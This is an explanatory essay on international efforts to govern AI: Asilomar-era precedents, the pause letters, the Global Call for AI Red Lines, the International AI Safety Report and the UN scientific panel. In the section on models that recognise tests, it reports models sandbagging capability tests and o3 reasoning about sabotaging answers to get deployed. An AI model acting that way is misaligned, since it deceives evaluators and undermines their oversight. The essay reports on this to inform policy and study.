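No evidence has emerged that anyone broke the 1974 halt. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people who ran those laboratories mostly knew one another. The halt covered only a short list of experiments, so biologists who complied still had plenty of other work. The proposed meeting also gave everyone a date to reconsider the halt.

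The later guidelines were enforceable because nearly all the laboratories depended on public grants that the NIH could withdraw. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

In a 2008 *Nature* article, Berg advised scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. By that standard, it was already too late when AI researchers wrote their first open letter.

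### What Asilomar left out

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) cites the Asilomar conference as a case in which experts gained influence by working together, and notes the argument that their openness stimulated public interest and better-informed policy debate. Critics point out that the organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda, which made agreement more likely. The Soviet Union was then building the secret biological weapons programme that defectors later exposed, and a norm for laboratory safety did not stop it.

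Most of the people who set the limits also wanted to do the research. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, and her colleagues have argued that the scientists kept broader questions about the purpose of genetic engineering away from the public by defining the problem as accidental escape. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did not feel that Asilomar had settled the matter, and in 1976 it imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them.

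The guidelines also left a gap for companies, because they bound only institutions that took federal money. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the same year the guidelines appeared. Congress considered bills to extend them to everyone but passed none. Companies generally followed the rules voluntarily, which was easier because the rules were getting looser.

### Two calls for AI developers to stop

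In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but also that the letter lacked technical nuance and that work on extending GPT-4 was continuing. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month the letter appeared. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. The statement called reducing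 the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not commit them to any action.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. No state has enacted the prohibition. President Trump used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general in his September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

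Frontier AI developers are few, as gene-splicing laboratories were in 1974, but private investors pay for most of their work, so no public funder can stop it by withdrawing a grant. The 1974 signatories gave up a few experiments, whereas the AI letters asked companies to give up their next product. Berg, Cohen and Boyer were also observing the pause they asked of others, while most signatories of the 2023 letter had no frontier model to stop training. The AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 were closer to the work, though they addressed their request to the US government.

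### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A red line is a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as the UN General Assembly met in New York. They wanted governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

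By mid-2026 more than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations had backed the call. The signatories included 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award, the former president of Ireland, Mary Robinson, and the former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, Ahmet Üzümcü. Several people who had convened the Dialogues or signed their statements also joined. Unlike the Dialogues, the call attracted senior staff from the largest American developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's head of information security. These employees signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The Chinese developer Z.ai also signed.

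The text itself names no red lines. The organisers put examples in an accompanying list of questions and answers, and said that the campaign did not endorse any in particular. Six concern what people do with AI:

- giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons;
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human;
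- generating sexual images of children or manipulating minors;
- manipulating whole populations with superhuman powers of persuasion.

The other four concern the systems themselves. Developers would not release uncontrolled agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, or systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction. They would not develop systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control.

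The organisers suggested enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national regulators with power to license advanced systems, and an international body that would check compliance. Under their plan, the UN's new scientific panel would describe red lines that inspectors could verify, governments would endorse some of them at a summit in India in February 2026, and a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a fuller set. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

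### Signing for different reasons

The call drew immediate criticism for not listing specific prohibitions. Segerie, the director of CeSIA and one of the call's two lead organisers, responded in a series of forum comments. When one critic told him that the central question was what the lines are, he replied that putting a specific red line in the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team could not agree on the wording, and he thought some of the drafts would have done more harm than good.

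The organisers also left out the word "extinction" because it would have put off most of the former heads of state and the organisations. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. Segerie reasoned that loss of control comes before most of the worst outcomes, so people who fear extinction and people who fear something milder can both want to prevent it.

Lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a common rule or policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea to explain how judges with different philosophies can reach the same verdict. Stix and Maas proposed it for AI policy, where researchers worried about present harms such as biased algorithms were at odds with those worried about far more capable systems. They think it suits cases where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end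 soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters disagreed deeply about where rights come from.

One argument for a broad coalition is that officials may treat a divided field as a collection of interest groups. A public quarrel in 2003 left nanotechnology with a reputation for controversy, and the contrasting example is the campaign against missile defence that preceded the 1972 treaty. The missile defence case supports a narrower lesson than the red lines campaign needs, because the missile experts agreed on what to limit.

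People who join a broad agreement may agree only on its wording. A diplomat who endorses "human control" may have drones in mind, while an AI researcher may mean models that train their successors. Neither has to notice the difference while the text stays vague, but when someone proposes a definition, one of them may discover that they never supported the rule.

The European Commission's expert group on AI, which Stix coordinated, ran into this problem. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, was assigned to help draft non-negotiable red lines for the group's 2019 ethics guidelines. He later wrote that industry representatives objected and that the published text used the phrase "critical concerns" instead. The vaguer language kept the group together. In 2024, legislators banned several practices outright in the EU's AI Act, including some kinds of social scoring.

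Agreement is even easier when nobody has to give anything up. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including staff from leading American companies and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore to identify priorities for AI safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control systems after release. It stresses the importance of technical red lines or risk thresholds, but as a subject for research, so a company can support every priority in the document and still release its next model on schedule. The research is still useful because nobody can enforce a limit on AI self-improvement without a way to measure it.

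### Turning a red line into a test

Segerie regards "no uncontrolled self-improvement" as an essential red line because self-improving systems could lead to the superintelligence that many signatories fear. The organisers' version prohibits systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without "explicit human authorization". An inspector could not apply this rule, because every developer already uses software to improve software and an executive could say that approving the annual budget authorised everything.

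OpenAI's safety framework, which Segerie quotes, already has a definition to start from. If a model becomes a superhuman research scientist, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same applies if, for several months, a model makes a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks). That example implies that a generation took twenty weeks in 2024.

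The second condition is measurable but late. At four weeks per generation, a developer that waited three months to be sure would be three generations further on before it stopped. An earlier warning would help, and so would grading the precautions as the Asilomar participants did. The rule could work like this:

| Time to make one generation's progress | What the developer must do | What the inspector checks |
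|---|---|---|
| More than 10 weeks | Have a named person approve each large training run in advance | A random sample of approvals against data-centre records |
| Between 4 and 10 weeks | Tell the inspector, and get a second approval from outside the project | Whether the approvers can explain the run, and how quickly staff can stop it in a surprise drill |
| 4 weeks or less | Start no new large runs until the inspector accepts the safeguards | Computing and power records, to confirm that training has stopped |

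The inspector would measure progress with a fixed set of tests and keep some of them secret so that the developer could not train a model to pass them. The rule would also need to define "large" as an amount of compute. Both that amount and the ten-week threshold would be arbitrary, but this is not a serious objection. Segerie points out that safety limits in nuclear power and aviation are arbitrary too, and that having a threshold matters more than its exact value.

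Other problems are harder. A company that buys five times as much hardware might speed up without any self-improvement, so the inspector would also have to find out how much of the work people did. Developers could split one large run into several small ones. A tired engineer could approve hundreds of runs a day without reading the requests. And the tests stop measuring progress once models get full marks.

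IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 Beijing statement, called for developers to carry the burden of proof, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. An ambiguous result would then count against the developer. Developers would have much less incentive to keep poor records, but they would also fight harder over how the red lines are defined.

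### What governments had done by December 2026

Within days of the campaign's launch, Bengio presented the call to the UN Security Council, and Segerie reported that almost every country there favoured some red lines. Segerie's examples mostly concern weapons. France and China both spoke against weapons that kill without human control. Banning such weapons is an older diplomatic cause and would not restrict a frontier developer's training runs. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI, although Trump had offered to lead work on an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons.

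Over the following months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and met diplomats from more than twenty countries. They report that the same six dangers, including loss of control, came up independently at every workshop. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds, because the organisers convened the workshops and had already published their own examples.

In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines and complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a statement calling for mandatory testing before release (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*). They also asked UN members to explore an institution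 that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crossed a capability threshold. They did not specify the thresholds, and neither the United States nor China was among the 20 countries.

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 speakers in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump told the Assembly that he totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, but it falls far short of a prohibition.

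The Paris declaration of 9 November came closest to a commitment. Developers that signed it promised to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which was close to one of the campaign's examples. They also agreed to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) gives slightly different numbers and notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. CeSIA, which had helped run the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration set no shared limit on risk, so a company could build a shutdown mechanism without ever having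 to use it.

By early December, governments had not reached the agreement that the organisers wanted by the end of the year. On 24 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Segerie had said after the launch that hundreds of media reports were a good result even if the policy never came about. That is a reasonable way to judge a publicity campaign, but the call's goal was an agreement between governments, which is harder to achieve.

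### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on a core principle: humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

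- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's government is taking up a norm much like the one in the red lines call, though there is no sign that the petition persuaded him. His office points to his conversations with company leaders and with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. The institute also gives him a staff of experts who can turn a principle into tests, which the petitioners lacked. He has offered the experts' help to other countries and to the companies.

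The compact would also be an incompletely theorised agreement, because governments could sign it for different reasons, such as worry about extinction or about cyberattacks. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block the text. The easiest way to get both to sign would be to keep the guardrails general.

Taken literally, the principle that humans must always keep control means developers should not build more powerful systems until someone can show that humans will control them. The institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on such systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham did not conclude that developers should wait. The institute is due to publish proposals for international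 standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Unless they set a level of risk at which a developer must stop, each company will keep deciding for itself when to stop.

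## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It aims to settle as many arguments about how dangerous AI is as the evidence allows, whereas the organisers of the red lines call avoided those arguments. Bengio chairs the project, and more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition. The report does not recommend policies.

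### How the experts write it

In November 2023, thirty countries at the AI safety summit in Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a scientific report on frontier AI. Britain, the host, commissioned Bengio to lead it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) described the rounds of review in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The work goes like this:

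1. The chair decides the scope and chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers.
2. The writers summarise published research. They may cite work that has not gone through peer review, because the field moves too fast to wait for it, but only if they judge its quality to be high.
3. Outside specialists read early drafts.
4. A combined draft goes to the senior advisers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to an advisory panel whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations.
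5. The writers decide which comments to accept. If the panel cannot agree on something, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix.

The chair has the final say over the report's content and wording. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired the report, but governments have much more power over the IPCC. Government representatives approve its summaries line by line, and a full assessment typically takes five to seven years, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. Bengio's team published an interim report in six months. The drawback is that no government has committed itself to any of the text.

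Britain also provides the secretariat, the staff who organise the work. DSIT, the British technology ministry, said in January 2025 that it would continue to do so until a suitable international home was agreed. Nine of the 14 people on the 2026 secretariat work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which says its total budget is £66 million a year. The other five are at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio has said that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence, though he also sits on AISI's advisory board.

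### The editions and their backers

| Publication | Date | Contributors | Countries with a panel nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 experts | 30 |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 experts | 30 |
| Two Key Updates | October and November 2025 | A smaller writing team | 30 in October |
| Second full report | February 2026 | More than 100 experts | 29 |

Bengio (2024) published the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* for a summit in Seoul, and full reports followed before summits in Paris and Delhi. The European Union and the United Nations nominated panel members for each report, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, joined them for the first full report.

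Work on the *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. Within weeks, OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model, which did much better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. On one test it achieved a result that many experts, including Bengio, had thought was out of reach. Bengio (2025) added a note to the front of the report saying that AI had gained capabilities since the report's risk assessments were written.

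The Key Updates, both titled *International AI Safety Report 2025*, were a response to this problem. The first covered capabilities and risks, and in it Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that important changes could happen within months or even weeks. The second (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

The United States is the only country to have left the panel. Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce was its representative for the interim report and the first full report, but the 2026 edition lists no American nominee. Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on drafts and then declined to back the final version. The government gave no public reason. It had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before, so it may have objected to international commitments in general rather than to anything in the report. The 2026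 edition describes its panel as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct only because the total includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

Governments can back the report without endorsing its findings, and each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views. But panel members are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's notice about the panel, *International AI Safety Report*. Since 2026, nobody has had that role in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

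### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave well during the test and differently afterwards. The International AI Safety Report's treatment of this danger changed a great deal in thirteen months.

In January 2025 the argument that training might teach sufficiently capable AI systems to behave well only when observed was mostly theoretical. Bengio and the other writers compared this possibility to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off only while its owner is at home. They thought the available evidence had "not yet shed much light" on how likely it was.

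In a small number of studies available by October, models recognized that they were being tested and gave answers that misled the evaluators. The report's October update still said only that systems "may be able to" do this, and it stressed that most of the evidence came from laboratories.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote, with much less hedging than before, that it had "become more common" for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. In another, OpenAI's o3 generated intermediate reasoning that said the task might be a test and considered whether to sabotage its answers in order to be deployed.

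The wording kept pace with the evidence, which had grown from an analogy to results reported by both outside evaluators and developers. But the same edition contained a more reassuring judgement, that current systems did not consistently show the abilities needed for loss of control outside the laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in came five months later. People could regain control without extreme cost, so it was not loss of control as the report defines it. Still, anyone relying on the February text in August would have underestimated what agents could do.

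The findings on biological weapons changed less. The January 2025 edition reported that one company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The October update cited a study in which language models outperformed 94 percent of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. It also reported that developers including Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. The 2026 edition repeats this point.

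So the report's writers became more confident that models had relevant knowledge, but not that a novice could use it to build a weapon. Studies of that question are rare because they are expensive and raise legal and ethical problems. Much of the research is also classified, and the writers use only published sources.

### How the report handles disagreement

The report's rules require its writers to say where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. One panel member, the Irish representative, used the right to dissent from the interim report. Pouget and colleagues quote the representative's concern that its general tone was "excessively negative".

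The International AI Safety Report describes the different camps in its main text for most disagreements. The January 2025 edition, for example, reported broad consensus that existing AI could not cause loss of control, but disagreement about the next several years. Some experts considered it implausible in that period, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it could be so severe. This approach is fair to each camp, but a minister reading the report cannot tell whether the camps are the same size.

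The 2026 edition better explains the causes of the dispute. Bengio and colleagues trace it to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. Researchers can investigate each separately. The edition also includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress.

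### The evidence dilemma

AI can gain new abilities quickly, but researchers need time to find out how those abilities affect society. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures and then find them hard to remove, while one that waits for strong evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

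Loss of control is the hardest risk to prepare for. The International AI Safety Report pointed out in 2025 that if progress were extremely rapid and AI systems commonly behaved well only when observed, there might not be enough time to prepare once the risk became clear. But preparation also has drawbacks, and the danger may never materialise.

The International AI Safety Report mentions two approaches that could make the choice easier. One is to agree in advance which findings will trigger which safeguards. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. The other is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, as the signatories of the Venice statement wanted.

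The American guidelines on recombinant DNA show that a government can act early and loosen its rules later. This approach would be harder with AI because a model that recognises tests can produce false evidence of safety. For the same reason, if a government waits for a clear sign of danger, its tests may be unable to detect one. That strengthens the case for early measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as requiring developers to report incidents.

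### Two other designs

Five days before the Bletchley summit, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published their *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The authors included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank; Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

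Their panel would have regularly assessed AI's capabilities and risks and estimated when it would reach technical milestones. Like Bengio's group, it would have focused on safety and had no power to make policy. But it would also have helped develop internationally recognised tests, and protected companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing details. The authors wanted stable funding that would leave the panel completely independent, but left open who would provide it.

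The International AI Safety Report has the scientific leadership and narrow focus described in the proposal, but lacks the tests, permanent funding and confidential information. The lack of confidential information matters most, because developers know things about their newest models that outsiders will not read in a journal for months, if ever. However, a panel that depended on companies' goodwill for this information might have been reluctant to criticise them, and two of the people who wrote the proposal were running AI companies at the time.

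Pouget and colleagues approached the problem differently in August 2024, after a workshop that Carnegie held with an AI governance group at Oxford. They argued that no single body could win the support of most governments and still keep up with the technology, so they recommended two reports:

- The UN would produce a broad assessment every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved in the drafting.
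- Independent scientists would produce a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, with more countries taking part than in the British process and a permanent home.

Three possible hosts were considered for the second report. The network of government AI safety institutes had the technical knowledge but included few countries. The OECD had plenty of experience with annual reports, but China was unlikely to become an equal partner in it. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was more independent and inclusive, but its funding was less secure.

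By 2026 the two-report plan was partly in place. The UN had its own panel, and Bengio's team had narrowed their report's scope to avoid duplicating its work. But the report still had no permanent home, and Britain and Mila were still running the secretariat. A future British government could end the arrangement by cutting a single budget item.

### Who has used it

Governments have used the report in their communications. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DSIT described it as a scientific evidence base for policymakers around the world, and the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) page introduces it to Australian readers. Neither shows that anyone changed a decision after reading the report.

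California offers a better example, though the International AI Safety Report's influence there was indirect. In June 2025 experts led by Cuéllar and two others published a study of frontier AI policy for the state's governor. The study cited the report as evidence, along with many other sources. Legislators drew on the study when they wrote the frontier AI law that California passed that September, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

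Some of the report's influence probably comes through its contributors. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, chaired another, and Nuria Oliver, Spain's panel member, co-chaired a third. They would have brought their knowledge to the drafting even if nobody else involved had read the report.

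It is easier to find evidence that companies influence the report than that the report influences companies. The 2026 edition's chart of AI's abilities in biology and chemistry relies on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An asterisk marks sources from AI companies, which helps readers notice this reliance but does not give them an independent measurement.

### Criticism and replies

Pouget and colleagues praised the interim report but objected that it left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people, and that it covered only risks, although many countries care at least as much about benefits. The 2026 edition is narrower still and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The writers reply that they can be most useful where scientific understanding is weakest, and that others are studying the broader effects. This is a reasonable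 division of labour, but it may lose readers in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, where probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI and officials may have more urgent questions than how a frontier model behaves in tests.

The same paper criticised the process for involving only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, and for giving the chair full editorial control under rules that Britain had written alone. Bengio also has strong public views about the danger. His fellow convenors of the International Dialogues, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are all senior advisers to the report. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the first full report, helped coordinate the writing of the Singapore Consensus (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025, contributor list). Because the same people contributed to several of these documents, agreement between them does not amount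 to several independent opinions.

Bengio included people who do not share his views, which is a good reply to the charge of bias. The senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote that argument, is one of the report's writers. The text is also much more cautious than the open letters Bengio has signed.

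The decision not to recommend policies is harder to assess. Pouget and colleagues support it because scientists who prescribe solutions risk losing their credibility and getting caught up in international politics. Without it, China and the United States probably would not both have joined the first panel. But governments can welcome a report that makes no recommendations and still not change their policies.

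The report could be more useful without giving up its neutrality. The 2026 edition already ends its sections on particular risks with the challenges they pose for policymakers. The report could also compare the likely effects of specific choices. For example, it could estimate how many additional dangerous capabilities testers would find if they had an extra month with a model before its release, and leave governments to decide whether the extra month is worth the delay.

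## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a science-policy body, meaning that it assesses evidence for governments but does not make policy. Its mandate comes from the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel has a broader subject than Bengio's report, which has the backing of about thirty countries and covers only the dangers of advanced AI.

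The panel has much the same purpose as the IPCC, but governments kept far less control over it. It published its first report about four months after its first meeting, and a brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the break-in ended. Governments did not have to approve either document, so they are not obliged to defend them.

### What the General Assembly created

World leaders promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly settled the details almost a year later, on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

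Under the resolution, 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. Each year they write one report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which should inform policymakers without telling them what to do. They can also write shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new yearly UN meeting, and can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

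The panel's job is to summarise existing research. Its members have no right to see a company's models or records. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, published by the UN's information office for western Europe (UNRIC), states that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

Governments also excluded military AI from the panel's scope. This probably made agreement easier, as leaving out biological weapons did at Asilomar. But an AI agent that can break into a company's computers could also try to break into a defence ministry's, and the resolution does not explain how panel members should treat a danger that is both civilian and military.

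The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. UN staff support it within existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that opens in September 2027, although the members serve until February 2029.

### Choosing forty people

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, held an open call and picked 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. According to Brookings, 140 countries were involved in the selection. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. The final list covers 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

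The UN General Assembly created the panel without a vote, according to its record. Six months later, the United States insisted on a vote on the appointment of the panel's members. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote.

The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The panel cannot regulate anything, so the complaint makes more sense as a warning about what might follow the panel. Uruguay's representative replied for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. She regretted the vote and said that developing countries needed a fair say in how the world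 governs AI, a technology that could improve their health services and schools.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records two other statements that anticipated later arguments. Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Ukraine's representative objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

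American opposition has damaged the UN panel less than it damaged Bengio's other report, which no longer has an American nominee on its advisory panel. The two Americans on the UN panel, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve as individuals, and the resolution gives their government no way to recall them. However, they cannot make the US government read the panel's work.

### The climate and biodiversity panels

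In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke compares the panel with the IPCC and with IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. The last column of the table describes an alternative that three Oxford researchers proposed while governments were still negotiating.

| | Climate (IPCC) | Biodiversity (IPBES) | UN AI panel | Oxford proposal |
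|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | Governments and experts | Governments and experts | The 40 members, within a broad mandate | Experts, within four fixed topics |
| Who approves the main summary | Governments, line by line | Governments | The 40 members | A council of 40 states, by a two-thirds vote |
| Who makes the rules of procedure | All member states | All member states | The panel's own leaders | Mostly fixed in advance |
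| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year | One year |

The AI panel's members first met on 3 March 2026, met in person in Madrid in April, and released a long report on 1 July. By comparison, a climate scientist's draft goes through several years of checking before it reaches a minister. The panel reasonably called its report "preliminary", since it shows signs of haste. A chart of test scores has two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May, and the disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning unanimous. These slips don't affect the findings, but they suggest that nobody had much time to look for errors that would.

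Independence also has a political drawback. Governments find it awkward to reject a climate summary after their diplomats have argued over every line. By contrast, an official who dislikes something in the AI report can point to its disclaimer, which says the text represents the views of neither the UN nor any government.

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. After the resolution passed, Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, said the bloc had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

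The richer countries were probably right in this case. The IPCC works by consensus, and Oweke writes that its approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Under the same procedure, the United States could have disputed every sentence of a report by a panel it did not think should exist. Governments would have had more reason to support the final text, but the report might still be unfinished.

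The negotiators also failed to explain how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure, an omission that is harder to defend. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution. The IPCC and IPBES settle their rules in meetings of all their member governments. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs had to work out for themselves how to choose evidence, review drafts and settle disputes, with 40 colleagues who mostly meet online and, in Oweke's judgement, mostly do not know how the UN works.

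### A design with more government in it

The Oxford researchers tried to give governments a say without letting any one of them block a report. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, responded to a negotiating draft from March 2025 that had two committees, one of 40 advisers and one of 20 experts. They proposed three layers:

- A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, would approve the experts and the final report.
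- A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would write the annual report.
- Four working groups, each with another 15 to 20 experts, would study AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use in development.

The council would try to reach consensus but could approve the report by a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. A state that objected to a finding could add a footnote, but it would need 26 other states to agree to change the experts' wording.

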